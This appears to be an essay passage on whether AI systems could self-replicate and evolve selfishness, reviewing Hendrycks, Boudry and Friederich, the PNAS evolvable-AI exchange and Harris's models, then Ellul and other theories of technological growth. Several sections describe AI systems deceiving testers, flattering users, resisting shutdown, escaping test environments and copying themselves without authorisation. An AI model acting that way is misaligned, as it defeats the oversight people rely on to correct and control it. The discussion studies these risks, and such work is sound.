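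A member of the 1980 NASA group objects to drawing too sharp a line here. In a forwarded email headed *FYI*, he describes a "Fallacy of the Substrate", the mistake of claiming that a machine doesn't reproduce if its raw materials are too refined. These could range from a hot gas of separate atoms to sheet metal or finished computer chips. The group's joke example was a robot that makes another robot by inserting the second robot's only missing part, a fuse.

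He is right that there is no natural place to draw the line, and animals also need some ready-made molecules. But the robot with the fuse can multiply only as fast as somebody else builds robots without fuses. Likewise, the number of AI copies running at once can grow only as fast as people build computers or free existing ones from other work.

Controlling the supply of chips would therefore be a weaker safeguard against a self-copying program than against a self-copying factory. It would limit how many copies could eventually run, but a program could still spread through the many computers that already exist, just as smallpox spread through people without having to make them.

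## Evolution: would selection make machines serve themselves?

Copying alone doesn't make a program more selfish, because identical copies all behave like the original. But if the copies differ in ways that affect how many further copies each one leaves, the population changes over time, as Tierra's did when parasites spread through it. Several writers fear that the same process will produce machines that look after themselves at people's expense.

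### Which technologies meet the conditions?

In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin listed three conditions for natural selection. Two philosophers, Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, use a later version of the list, which comes to roughly this:

1. Variation: the members of a population differ from one another.
2. Differential fitness: some kinds survive or reproduce more than others.
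3. Heredity: offspring tend to resemble their parents in the features that matter for this.

The conditions don't mention genes or even life, so a population of machines could meet them. Variation matters because selection has nothing to work on without it. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, derives a standard result for the case where copying is perfect:

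rise in average fitness per generation = variance in fitness ÷ average fitness

Fitness here means the number of copies a member of the population leaves. Suppose half the programs in a population leave one copy each and the other half leave three. Average fitness is 2 and the variance is 1. The better copiers make up three-quarters of the next generation, which raises the average by 0.5, the variance divided by the original average. If every program left two copies, the variance would be zero and the average would not change. Copying errors also affect the average, usually lowering it, because most random changes do harm.

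| | Do members differ? | Do the differences affect how many copies there are? | Do copies inherit them? | Who controls the copying? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tierra's programs | Yes, through random errors | Yes | Yes | Nobody |
| A worm on ordinary computers | Hardly at all | Rarely | Yes | Nobody, but programmers write the new versions |
| Mobile phones | Yes, by design | Yes, through sales | Yes, through drawings and software | Manufacturers and buyers |
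| AI models | Yes, by design and training | Yes, through use and funding | Yes, through code, data and trained numbers | Developers, and anyone who downloads an open model |

Phones and AI models meet all three conditions, at least loosely. Boudry and Friederich point out that most products descend from earlier ones and that buyers decide which lines continue. Heredity is messier than in animals, because a company can copy a feature from a rival's product line. But meeting the conditions does not by itself make machines serve themselves. Phones have competed for decades and have not yet developed any tendency to resist being replaced.

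### Hendrycks's argument

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that much more follows in the case of AI. His argument has four steps:

1. AI systems will vary, developers will copy the successful ones, and some will spread more than others.
2. Natural selection will therefore act on them, and competition between companies and between countries may make it stronger than the designers' intentions.
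3. Natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. Cooperation evolves only in special circumstances, such as among relatives, and these won't hold between AI systems and people.
4. So the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish.

He illustrates this with a story he calls speculative. A careful company tells its AI agent never to break the law, while a less careful one tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent can do everything the first can and a little more, so it tends to do better, and other companies adopt agents like it. As months pass without a mistake, managers stop checking and hand over bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. Agents that persuade people not to switch them off last longer than agents that don't. Eventually AI systems design their own successors, and generations pass in minutes.

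The lawbreaking example doesn't hold in every case. In one version, the less careful company's agent is allowed to risk getting caught only if the fines don't exceed the profits. Where fines do exceed profits, the same competition would favour the law-abiding agent. Selection favours whatever is rewarded, so whether it favours selfishness depends on courts and customers.

The word "selfish" also has a broad meaning in this argument. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on Hendrycks's paper, counts as selfish any trait that expands an AI system's influence at people's expense. A system that helped engineers build cleverer but less understandable systems would count, even if it didn't aim at its own survival. Selection could easily favour that sort of trait, but showing that it will produce systems that resist being switched off would take a further argument.

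### Dogs and wolves

In a 2025 reply to Hendrycks, Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems can meet Lewontin's conditions, but they think his argument uses "natural selection" in two senses. The broad sense covers any process that meets the conditions, even if a breeder does all the choosing, while the narrow sense requires that nobody chooses. In their view, Hendrycks shows that AI systems undergo selection in the broad sense, but only the narrow kind tends to produce selfish creatures.

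Dogs meet all three conditions, since they vary, they inherit temperament, and some leave far more puppies than others. Yet many breeds are meek and obedient, because people let such dogs breed and often kill the ones that attack humans. Looking after itself nearly always helps a wolf leave offspring. But under domestication, humans control which individuals reproduce, so the traits that help are the ones the breeder wants.

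Boudry and Friederich warn that a domesticated system isn't necessarily safe, because breeders don't always want something harmless. Some people have bred dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for killing.

Many cases fall between a wolf and a lapdog. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith places evolving populations in a "Darwinian space", which rates them on several scales, including how faithfully members copy themselves, whether small changes have small effects, and how much success depends on a member's own features rather than luck. Wild mice are close to a textbook case of Darwinian evolution, while empires are marginal because they grow and shrink without clearly having offspring.

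Boudry and Friederich put the most weight on how far foresight guides the process, and it guides AI development far more than the evolution of mice. Engineers redesign large parts of a system at once, borrow freely from other systems, and decide which versions to release. GPT-4 didn't produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild and leaving slightly altered copies of itself. AI systems now do a growing share of the design work on their successors, but, as Harris notes, people still decide which ones get computers to run on. This human control of reproduction is a difference between AI systems and wild animals that bears directly on whether selection will make AI systems selfish.

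Domesticated animals can escape this control. *What do we owe feral animals?* describes feral animals as descendants of domestic ones that live in the wild and breed without human oversight. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that it could be gravely dangerous if AI systems began copying themselves without human oversight and competing for computing time and money, but they deny that competition between AI companies already amounts to this.

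### Competition between companies

A company may want a safe product and still release a risky one because a rival is about to release its own. Nobody has to intend this result, so one might call the selection blind after all. Boudry and Friederich answer by pointing to aviation and nuclear power, which both became safer in competitive markets. Airlines compete partly on their safety records, and the Lockerbie bombing of 1988, which exposed failures in Pan Am's security, helped to bankrupt the company. Nuclear power now causes very few deaths per unit of energy, although early critics expected cheap reactors to replace safe ones.

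Aviation is a favorable example, though, because customers risk their own lives when they fly and so have a strong reason to choose a safe airline. With many AI systems, the harm would fall on somebody else. A company can profit when its AI agent talks pensioners into buying bad insurance, and the pensioners had no say in choosing the agent. With cars, buyers wanted brakes that worked, but cleaner exhaust came largely from laws. Boudry and Friederich allow for such differences, since they claim only that competition needn't erode safety where customers, regulators and liability laws reward it.

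Their own account of culture raises a harder problem. They say that when people copy songs, rituals and habits without much thought, the result is fairly blind evolution, which can spread addictions and superstitions against the copiers' own interests. By that standard, copying by humans counts as domestication only if somebody notices the trait and wants it. When millions of people each keep the app they find hardest to put down, they select for apps with that trait, but few of them would say they wanted this.

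### Evolvable AI

In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels addressed whether selection would make machines serve themselves in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). They define "evolvable AI" as systems whose parts, learning rules and conditions of use can evolve. Their abstract, which appears in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, distinguishes a breeder scenario, in which people set the standard of success and control reproduction, from an ecosystem scenario, in which selection arises from an open environment and human control weakens. They argue that ecosystem scenarios reliably produce cheating, parasitism and deception, even among very simple programs.

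The danger could come well before AI systems are cleverer than people, according to HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, which gives the rabies virus as an example. The virus has five genes and no brain, yet it can make an infected dog aggressive while filling the dog's saliva with virus, so that the dog spreads it by biting. The virus is a good counterexample to the claim that only a superior intelligence could manipulate us.

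Like the bacterium, the rabies virus shows only that something is possible. It can manipulate dogs because its ancestors evolved in mammals for a very long time. A self-copying program would also have to evolve before it developed an equally effective strategy. It might take much less time, because it could pass on what it had learned and improve itself by design, without waiting for a lucky mutation.

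The three researchers reject the comparison with farm animals. Farmers bred sheep for wool and cows for milk, traits that don't help the animals escape. Developers select AI systems for intelligence, which could help a system deceive its testers or escape, so each round of selection might weaken the developers' control. The researchers also warn that any imperfect control on reproduction will select most strongly for whatever evades it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria.

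### How a partial control selects for resistance

Suppose that one unit in a million resists some control, where a unit could be a bacterium or a copy of a program. In each round, the control removes 99 per cent of the ordinary units but only 10 per cent of the resisters. The survivors then multiply until the population is back to its old size. Since 1 per cent of ordinary units survive a round and 90 per cent of resisters do, the ratio of resisters to ordinary units rises 90-fold each time:

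ratio after n rounds = (1 ÷ 999,999) × (0.90 ÷ 0.01)ⁿ

| Round | Share of all units the control removes | Resisters as a share of the regrown population |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.0% | 0.009% |
| 2 | 99.0% | 0.8% |
| 3 | 98.3% | 42% |
| 4 | 61.5% | 98.5% |
| 5 | 11.3% | 99.98% |

Anyone who counted only the units the control removed would notice almost nothing wrong for three rounds, but by the fifth the control hardly works. Making it harsher may not help. If it removed 99.9 per cent of the ordinary units and still only 10 per cent of the resisters, resisters would reach 45 per cent after two rounds instead of three. Removing every unit would solve the problem, but Boudry's essay *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026) points out that smallpox is the only infectious disease people have eradicated.

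The calculation works only if at least one resister exists at the start, and the chance of that in a population of 10,000 would be only about 1 in 100. Resistance also has to pass to the offspring without slowing their growth, and the survivors have to be the ones that repopulate. Finally, the control has to stay the same, whereas security engineers change theirs when it starts to fail.

When people choose what to copy, the survivors no longer repopulate the group. Suppose a company runs a million copies of a program, one of which resists removal, and replaces the copies it removes with fresh copies of a tested original that doesn't resist. The resister will probably survive the first round, but it won't be copied. The expected number of resisters is 0.9 after one round and about 0.66 after four, compared with about 985,000 after four rounds if the survivors were copied. A doctor treating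 an infection can't do this, because the bacteria that survive the drug are the ones that multiply in the patient.

The company's method works only while it controls every copy. If the resister reaches a computer where it can copy itself, its descendants there can inherit the resistance, and the original calculation applies to them. This is why the three researchers want humans to have complete control over the reproduction of AI systems.

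### The exchange in PNAS

*Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* is the longer version of a commentary by Boudry that PNAS then printed as "Domesticated, not feral". He agrees that feral AI systems would be very hard to stamp out and that trying to do so would breed tougher ones, but he disputes how close we are to having any. The three researchers had cited the Darwin Gödel Machine as a step towards an ecosystem scenario. This system keeps an archive of coding programs, picks one, has a language model write an altered version, and tests the result. Boudry replies that people wrote the tests, which involve fixing bugs and solving coding problems, so people still decide which programs reproduce.

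Boudry also denies that more intelligence means less control. Chess programs now play far better than any grandmaster and are no harder to control than before. But skill at chess is useful only in chess, while a system that writes software and talks to people has skills that would help it escape. He is right that these skills don't create a wish to escape, but they would make a system that somehow acquired one more likely to succeed.

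The three researchers had also objected that nobody controls the breeding overall. Anyone can download an open model, alter it and pass it on, so the situation looks to them more like ecology than farming. Boudry answers that dogs and crops never had a central breeding programme either. Thousands of breeders with different tastes produced many different dogs, and he argues that similar variety among AI systems makes it less likely that all of them will turn out selfish. That is a fair point about the average system, but the worst breeder matters much more with software, because one reckless person's program could make a million copies in a day, while a bad breeder's dog has only a few litters.

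If some AI systems did go feral, Boudry expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and security software, which has run for decades without a catastrophe. He notes that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts and that predators rarely wipe out their prey. He acknowledges that our ancestors were an exception, since they hunted several kinds of large animal to extinction. But he thinks feral AI systems would be different because they would face domesticated ones working for us, rather than large, unintelligent animals. His optimism therefore depends on the domesticated systems being about as capable as the feral ones.

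In *Reply to Boudry*, published in PNAS on 2 July, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue that even controlled breeding can go wrong, because testers can only observe how a complex system behaves and may miss rare disasters. Suppose a system fails badly once in a million uses and the testers try it 100,000 times. They have about a 10 per cent chance of seeing the failure. If people then use the system 100 million times a day, it will fail about 100 times a day.

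The reply also says that AI systems have already copied themselves without explicit instructions, and that some have made unauthorised copies by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. Müller and colleagues concede that this ability didn't come from evolution, but they think it could let an ecosystem scenario begin. They call for regulation now, on the precautionary principle that a lack of certainty does not justify delaying action to prevent serious or irreversible harm.

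Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, replies that for thousands of years dog breeders also judged only by what they could see and knew nothing about genetics. This is true, but a hidden fault in a model is present in every copy, so it can affect far more people than a hidden fault in one puppy. He also objects that the precautionary principle ignores what people lose by waiting, as when several countries suspended a COVID vaccine over blood clots that the disease caused far more often. This objection is weaker against a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents, since hardly anyone would miss them, and Boudry supports that ban himself.

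Boudry mainly argues that language models only appear to deceive, because fooling a user doesn't lead to more copies of the model. By contrast, a moth whose wings fool predators is more likely to survive and pass on the genes for those wings. He adds that AI systems have no goals beyond what people have programmed into them, and that a system with no request to answer would stay idle forever.

This describes a chatbot better than an agent with a long task. One reader of the essay brought up the July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment. The attack shows that a system can go far beyond what anybody intended without a wish to survive. The agents were working on a security test, so the attack isn't evidence that they had evolved such a wish.

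A week after the reply, Rana and Singh (2026) tried to make the dispute easier to settle with a letter in the same journal, *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*. They propose assessing whether a system can start copies of itself, keep inherited changes, produce new variants, face selection, and act on the outside world. Their central question is "Can this system become a lineage?" The OpenLife agents, for example, rewrote their own instructions but left no offspring, so there was no lineage for selection to change. Rana and Singh would also require developers to keep records of descent for prompts, memories and model versions, as breeders keep pedigrees.

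### When programs compete to please a judge

Human choice can still go wrong if people choose programs by a test that disobedient ones can pass by cheating. The calculation for pesticide resistance doesn't carry over directly, because a pesticide is meant to kill every pest, while a test is meant to keep the good programs. Suppose every obedient program passes, along with 90 per cent of the secretly disobedient ones and 1 per cent of the openly disobedient ones. The secretly disobedient programs soon outnumber the openly disobedient ones, but become rarer relative to the obedient ones in every round. To overtake the obedient programs, they would have to gain more copies by cheating on the test than the obedient ones gain by doing good work.

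Harris models a world in which this could happen. People decide how much computing each program's descendants get, and the programs design their own successors. A biological mutation is usually small, and a later one can reverse it. A program might design a successor quite unlike itself, so Harris treats evolution as movement along an endlessly branching tree, with no way back. The amount of each program n in the next generation is

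yₙ(t + 1) = Σₘ Qₙₘ fₘ yₘ(t)

Here yₘ is the current amount of program m, fₘ is its fitness (the computing that people allot to its descendants), and Qₙₘ is the probability that m proposes n as its successor.

The model's first result is that fitness doesn't have to rise and can even fall towards zero, because nothing prevents each program from designing a slightly worse one. A program's long-run success depends on its whole line of descendants. Suppose program A produces ten successors, and each of them and their descendants produces only one, while program B and all its descendants produce two each. A's line leads 10 to 8 after three generations but trails 10 to 16 after four. Harris calls a line's long-run growth factor its lineage exponent.

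Fitness climbs to the highest level within reach if two further assumptions hold. The first is that fitness has an upper limit. The second, which Harris calls η-locking, is roughly that every program has at least some fixed chance of starting a line of descendants identical to itself. A good design can then last even if most of its successors are worse.

Harris shows that if real ability and fooling human judges both add to a program's fitness, evolution will favour both. For example, a program with 80 points for ability loses to one with 75 for ability and 10 for misleading the judges.

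This result helps answer an objection from Boudry and Friederich. They argue that a system would hide its selfishness from its breeders only if it were already selfish, so deception can't explain where selfishness comes from. In the model, though, a program needs no motive to mislead the judges. Some programs happen to do so, and the judges give them more computing resources. Developers can still retrain a system once they catch it misleading people, and Boudry thinks they do this now, but retraining works only against the deception they find.

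Harris suggests basing reproduction on objective performance at a well-defined computing task rather than on human judgement. But an objective score can reward the wrong thing, and his simple model leaves out communication between AI systems, as well as systems that adapt their designs to what people or other systems do.

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, study what happens when it does. In their model, every member of a lineage chooses between two actions, and only one of the two succeeds in each generation. If action A succeeds 80 per cent of the time, a lineage grows fastest in the long run when 80 per cent of its members choose A. If everyone chose A, the lineage would die out the first time B succeeded. The cost of having a share f choose A, when A succeeds with probability p, is

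lost growth = p log(p/f) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − f))

Suppose an evaluator wrongly rewards an even split. A system that generates variants of itself and keeps the ones with the best scores will settle at 50 per cent, and generating more variants will only get it there sooner. With p at 0.8 and f at 0.5, the formula gives 0.19, so the lineage typically grows about 18 per cent less per generation than it could, even though its scores have improved.

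In this model, natural selection can eventually correct the mistake, because lineages that actually perform well outgrow those that only score well. Lo and Zhao add that the correction may be slow. This contrasts with Hendrycks's account, since here guided improvement causes the problem and blind selection corrects it. But blind selection corrects only what limits growth, so it would spread a behaviour that hurt people if that behaviour helped the lineage grow.

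### Flattery rather than domination

If people keep control over which AI systems get copied, those systems should come to have the traits that people reward. Boudry says companies, regulators and customers all press for systems that are obedient and helpful, to the point of being timid and sycophantic. On this view, we should expect selection to produce flattering chatbots rather than domineering ones, because users would soon leave a chatbot that tried to dominate them.

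*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) supports part of this with a different argument. Like Jaeger, Heylighen traces goals to self-maintenance, and he concludes that language models, which take their goals from users' requests, have no drive of their own to survive or compete. But this describes only the systems people have built so far. Selection would act differently on a lineage of systems that had to compete for their own computing time.

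Flattery is also the sort of trait that Harris's model predicts. Suppose two chatbots read a plan for a restaurant that is bound to fail, and one says so while the other praises the plan. The owner would rate the flatterer higher that afternoon, but would probably rate the honest chatbot higher a year later, after the restaurant has closed. Selection for usefulness would favour the honest chatbot, but usefulness may take a year to show, while companies can measure satisfaction the same day.

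Hendrycks and Boudry disagree less here than they seem to, because they define selfishness differently. An AI system that flatters people gains influence over them at their expense, so it is selfish by the broad definition in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*. But it isn't trying to gain anything, so Boudry wouldn't call it selfish. The two writers could agree that AI systems will become flatterers and still disagree about whether they will ever resist being switched off.

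Selection for flattery could even weaken the controls that keep AI systems domesticated. If the people who decide which systems to copy rely on AI for advice, a system that always agrees with them may make them trust it too much. Boudry quotes researchers on evolvable AI who raised a related point by asking who was controlling whom when people bred stronger cannabis. He thinks the question is a trick of language, since the growers wanted strong cannabis and got it. His answer works for the growers, but less well for users who want to quit.

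### People and machines as one individual

All these arguments treat people and machines as separate, but selection sometimes joins separate organisms into one. The mitochondria in our cells descend from free-living bacteria that came to live inside another microbe, and mitochondria now reproduce only inside cells. The biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg suggest that humans and AI could likewise come to function as a single "evolutionary individual". AI systems would start as tools and become parts of a larger whole that selection acts on as a unit. *Between Cooperation and Convergence*, from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, describes this idea as still speculative.

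For that to happen, people and their AI systems would have to succeed or fail at reproducing together. At present they don't, since a child doesn't inherit a parent's chatbot and one model serves millions of unrelated people. Mutual dependence isn't enough, because Butler's clover and humble bee need each other and are still separate species. A company comes a little closer, since a successful one may open branches that combine workers and software in the same way. But the workers can leave for a rival, and the rival may well use the same software.

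If people and machines did merge, selection would usually work against a machine part that harmed the whole, because the part could spread only when the whole did. But what helped the part spread might not always help the whole. Most plants pass on mitochondria only through their seeds, and in some plants the mitochondria carry genes that stop the plant from making pollen. The plant can then no longer have offspring through its pollen, but this doesn't reduce the spread of the mitochondria, because pollen wouldn't have carried them.

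## Self-amplification: does technology drive its own growth?

Selection can explain why one kind of machine replaces another, but not why the total amount of technology keeps growing. The French sociologist Jacques Ellul (1912–1994) thought that technical progress produces further technical progress without anyone deciding its overall course. He called this self-augmentation. A colony of bacteria grows in a similar way, since every new cell can make more cells.

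### What Ellul meant by technique

Ellul wrote about *la technique*, which covers far more than machines. His definition, which the translator of his book *The Technological Bluff* quotes, includes all the fully efficient methods that people have worked out by reason, for any purpose. Assembly lines, filing systems, propaganda campaigns and standard ways of training teachers are all techniques in this sense.

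Ellul argued in *The Technological Society*, published in French in 1954, that efficiency used to be only one reason among many for choosing a tool. Sixteenth-century Swiss soldiers carried a great sword that came in at least nine shapes, because smiths made it in their own ways. As late as the nineteenth century, manufacturers put cast-iron flowers on sewing machines. Ellul thought that by his own time people took whichever method measured best, which was no more a choice than deciding whether 4 is greater than 3. Anyone could keep a traditional method, but would then lose to competitors who didn't.

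Ellul called technique autonomous because he thought it had escaped moral and political control in this way. According to Autonomies' *Jacques Ellul the necessary revolution* (2023), people build and run the system, but from inside it, and they judge it by values they have learned from it, such as productivity and control. Ellul's autonomy is therefore neither operational nor biological. Bookkeeping, for example, can't run unattended or make its own parts, but it is autonomous in his sense if no business can do without it.

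### Self-augmentation and its two laws

Ellul argued that technique grows by itself partly because thousands of people make small improvements, which add up until almost anyone who knows the field could take the next big step. For example, he pointed out that researchers in Germany, Norway, the Soviet Union, the United States and France had all reached nearly the same point in atomic research by 1939.

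He also noticed that a technique developed for one purpose often suits others. The internal-combustion engine made both the car and the submarine possible. Techniques also cause problems that seem to require more techniques. Kitchen waste-disposal units washed food scraps into rivers, where bacteria needed a lot of oxygen to break them down, so engineers had to find ways to put oxygen back into the water.

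Ellul formulated self-augmentation as two laws:

1. Within a given civilisation, technical progress is irreversible.
2. Technical progress tends to be geometric, which means that it multiplies instead of increasing by a fixed amount.

He limited the first law to techniques taken together, because a society that collapses can lose techniques and any single technique may stop improving. The second law depends on there being more ways to combine techniques as their number grows.

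This argument implies that technology should grow faster than it appears to. A set of n techniques contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 10 techniques make 45 pairs and 20 make 190. If a fixed share of all pairs produced a useful invention each year, technology would grow faster than any geometric progression, and as far as anyone can measure, it hasn't. Most pairs are useless, and somebody has to find the ones that aren't. The number of people with the time and money to look must therefore matter a great deal, although Ellul called human intervention only an "incidental cause".

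*Technique and Control*, a book on Ellul's thought, criticises him for playing down economic and political causes. Early printers, for example, had debts and overheads, so they had to keep finding new customers among scholars, churches and governments. The American military paid for ENIAC, an early electronic computer, because it needed ballistic calculations for its artillery.

In *The Technological System*, Ellul (1980) replied that governments pay for research because technology has already made it necessary. He compared technology to a market, which nobody sets out to create but which follows its own laws once many people are buying and selling. He added that when budget cuts stop research in one field, self-augmentation resumes in another after a delay. But it is hard to see what evidence could count against him if funding shows that technology drives its own growth and cuts show only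 that it will later grow somewhere else.

### Growth without feedback

In the same book, Ellul wrote that we must regard technology as an "organism" tending towards closure and self-determination. He put the word in quotation marks himself and didn't mean it literally. He described a modern automated factory as "not alive in any way", and he called it infantile to talk of machines that live or reproduce themselves. He also insisted that no technology can develop outside an economic, political and intellectual setting.

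His account of feedback is another reason not to take the word literally. By feedback he meant checking results and correcting a mistake at its source, which bacteria do chemically. When *E. coli* has made enough of the amino acid isoleucine, the isoleucine blocks the first enzyme in the series that produces it, which slows production.

Ellul thought the technological system had nothing like this. When a technique does harm, people usually add another technique to compensate and leave the first in place. Builders kept building the cheapest kind of housing for twenty years, although it was disastrous for its residents. He cited the supersonic airliner Concorde as a project that its backers had to finish even after they could see it was a mistake. The United States cancelled its own supersonic airliner in 1971, before one had flown, which weakens the example.

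He concluded that only people could provide the missing feedback. They would have to notice effects that engineers don't measure, such as loneliness in a housing estate, and then change how such estates were designed. He doubted that they would manage it, because the system had also shaped what they noticed.

Without feedback, technology resembles a population of organisms more than a single healthy organism. Bacteria in a flask of broth keep dividing until the food runs out or their own waste poisons them, and no cell monitors their total number. Ellul's description fits this population better than it fits a single bacterium. It also fits a forest fire, which isn't alive but grows by heating the trees around it.

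### Fitting the goal to the tool

The American political theorist Langdon Winner gave a more ordinary explanation for part of what Ellul described. His *Autonomous Technology* (1977) covers the long history of the idea that technology is out of control. He called one of the processes behind it reverse adaptation, in which people adjust their goals to suit the means they already have. People normally think of themselves as doing the opposite, choosing a goal and then looking for the means to reach it.

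Suppose a city that wants less rubbish builds an incinerator that has to burn 1,000 tonnes a day to cover its costs. Recycling then reduces the city's rubbish to 700 tonnes a day. The incinerator starts to lose money, so officials bring in rubbish from other towns and stop promoting recycling. The officials now need more rubbish, though nobody decided that more rubbish was good.

Ellul's own evidence includes a similar case. After the American government cut back the space programme in 1970, a report set out how the space agency NASA might continue its work. Everything in the report was open to question except whether to continue. Ellul saw this as technology augmenting itself. Reverse adaptation explains it just as well, because an agency with launch pads and thousands of trained engineers has strong reasons to look for new missions.

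Winner's mechanism requires only an organisation with expensive equipment and staff who want to keep their jobs. It better explains why people keep finding uses for an existing technology than why inventors keep producing new technologies.

### Momentum

The historian Thomas Hughes concluded from studying electric power that the technology doesn't drive itself, and that its development depends on social pressures as well as technical possibilities (Understanding Society, *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system*, 2020). In *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems* (1991), Hughes described technologies as "sociotechnical systems", which include companies, laws and engineers as well as machines.

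A large system of this kind acquires what Hughes called technological momentum. Its owners have invested in equipment, its engineers have learned particular skills, and its customers have arranged their lives around it, so they all have reasons to keep it going in the same direction. A young system is much easier to change because fewer people and less money are tied up in it. One of Hughes's examples was a German chemical firm whose engineers learned to make ammonia at very high pressure around the time of the First World War. After the war, the firm used the same skills and equipment to make methanol, and then petrol from coal.

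Part of this momentum comes from money already spent. Suppose power from an old station costs 7 cents a unit, 3 cents for building the station and 4 cents for running it, while power from a new design would cost 5 cents in total. Anyone starting from nothing would choose the new design. But the owner of the old station has already paid to build it, so switching saves money only if power from a new station costs less than 4 cents a unit, including the cost of building it.

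The essay *Momentum* treats Hughes's idea as saying that momentum limits people's choices without taking them away. Momentum can explain why a technology persists, but Ellul also wanted to explain why technology grows, and that requires another cause. The old power station's costs, for example, give its owner a reason to keep it running but no reason to build more.

### New technologies from old ones

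The economist Brian Arthur's theory comes closest to explaining technology's growth. He argues that inventors make new technologies by combining existing ones, and that each new technology can then become part of later ones. In 1912, for instance, engineers combined a vacuum tube called the triode with other standard parts to make an amplifier. The amplifier made possible the oscillator, which produces a steady radio wave, and together these devices led to radio broadcasting.

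Arthur and Polak (2004), in *The Evolution of Technology within a Simple Computer Model*, tested this idea with simulated logic circuits, which turn one set of ones and zeros into another. The journal *Complexity* published the study in 2006. The program worked as follows:

1. It started with a single component, a NAND gate, which has two inputs and gives 0 only when both of them are 1.
2. At each step, it picked up to 12 components at random and wired them together.
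3. It compared the result with a list of needs, such as adding two numbers. Each need was a table of the correct output for every possible input.
4. If the new circuit came closer to meeting a need than any earlier one, or did the same job more cheaply, the program kept it as a component for later steps.

After 250,000 steps, or about 20 hours, the most complex results included a circuit that could add two 4-bit numbers (0 to 15). When Arthur and Polak used a shorter list of needs that led up to addition, the program produced an 8-bit adder, which adds numbers up to 255, within 64,000 steps.

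Blind chance could not have done this. The number of different functions that a circuit with n inputs and m outputs could perform is

(2ᵐ)^(2ⁿ)

A circuit with two inputs and one output can have 16 possible functions. An 8-bit adder has 16 inputs and 9 outputs, which gives more than 10 to the power of 177,554 possible functions, and only one of them adds correctly. The program found it by keeping simple circuits that worked and building on them. One of these was the full adder, which adds two binary digits and a digit carried from the previous column. When the researchers removed the full adder from the list of needs, the program didn't find even a 2-bit adder in a million steps.

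Arthur's *An Experiment in Evolution* also describes uneven progress. Little happened for long periods, then a key circuit such as the full adder would appear and several larger adders would follow fairly quickly. Sometimes a better circuit made an old one obsolete, along with any components that only the old one had used, so the number of circuits in use could fall even as the total ever invented kept rising.

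These results support Ellul's claim that earlier techniques largely determine which new ones are possible. They don't support his claim that technique grows without human purposes, because Arthur and Polak wrote the list of needs. Without the list, the program would have had no basis for keeping one circuit rather than another. The kind of need also mattered, because the program often failed to produce matching circuits when the researchers replaced useful functions like addition with random tables of inputs and outputs.

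Arthur and Polak call technology autopoietic, or self-producing, but only if we "bracket the human activities that create new technologies". This is a very large condition, under which we could also say that novels produce themselves, since novelists borrow from earlier novels.

### What a growth curve can show

Ellul took the number of scientists and technicians, which he said had doubled every decade for a century and a half, as a sign that technique generates itself. But many things grow in this way. A quantity that grows by a fixed share r each year doubles in

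ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + r) years

A quantity that grows at 5 per cent a year doubles in about 14 years, whether it is patents, computers or money in the bank. At that rate, a deposit of £100 becomes more than £13,000 in a century. The deposit grows because the bank pays interest on the interest, and nobody takes this growth as a sign that the deposit is alive or wants to be larger.

Growth of this kind also needs inputs, and these run out. If the inputs can support no more than a quantity K, a common model of what happens is

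N(t) = K ÷ (1 + (K/N₀ − 1) × 1.05⁻ᵗ)

Here N₀ is the starting quantity and t is the number of years. The table compares unlimited growth at 5 per cent with limited growth that starts at almost the same rate. In the table, N₀ is 10 and K is 1,000.

| Year | Unlimited growth | Growth with a limit of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 25 | 34 | 33 |
| 50 | 115 | 104 |
| 100 | 1,315 | 571 |
| 150 | 15,080 | 938 |
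| 200 | 172,926 | 994 |

The two columns look almost the same for the first 50 years, so early growth is a poor guide to whether there is a limit. The number of scientists clearly has one, because a million scientists, doubling every decade, would after 130 years outnumber the eight billion people alive today.

Research budgets have limits as well. By Ellul's figures, American spending on research and development rose from 300 million dollars in 1946 to 25 billion in 1971, or about 19 per cent a year. At that rate, it would have reached about 2 trillion dollars in 1996, a quarter of the American economy, but actual spending that year was about a tenth as much.

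Ellul expected new fields to take over when old ones slowed down. He pointed out that radar and the splitting of the atom arrived after the historian Lewis Mumford had declared the age of mechanical progress nearly over. This is a fair reply, since technology as a whole can keep growing even if each successive field levels off. But new fields have to draw their researchers and money from the same economy as the old ones.

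People can also sustain a growth trend by working to match it. For decades, chip makers planned around Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles about every two years. Each company invested enough to stay on schedule because it expected its rivals to do the same. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) quotes a point by Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen that also applies here: even if technology doesn't drive history, influential people's belief that it does has real consequences.

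### The bicycle and its riders

Ellul thought that technicians only have to measure which method is best. In 1984 the sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker challenged this kind of view with a study of the bicycle. In an approach called the social construction of technology, they argued that groups of people decide what a technology becomes, and that "best" means little until those groups agree on what the technology is for.

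The usual bicycle of the 1870s had a huge front wheel, with the rider seated above it. Athletic young men liked it because it was fast and took courage to ride. Many women and older men thought it dangerous, since a rider who hit a stone could fly over the handlebars. Long skirts also made it almost impossible to ride. Pinch and Bijker said these groups were in effect looking at two different machines, one admirably daring and the other unsafe. The second group's complaints encouraged makers to try lower designs, from which the modern bicycle developed.

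The air-filled tyre has a similar history. John Dunlop introduced it in 1888 to reduce vibration. Racing cyclists didn't mind vibration and laughed at the fat tyres until riders who used them began to win races. The racers then accepted the tyres as a way to go faster.

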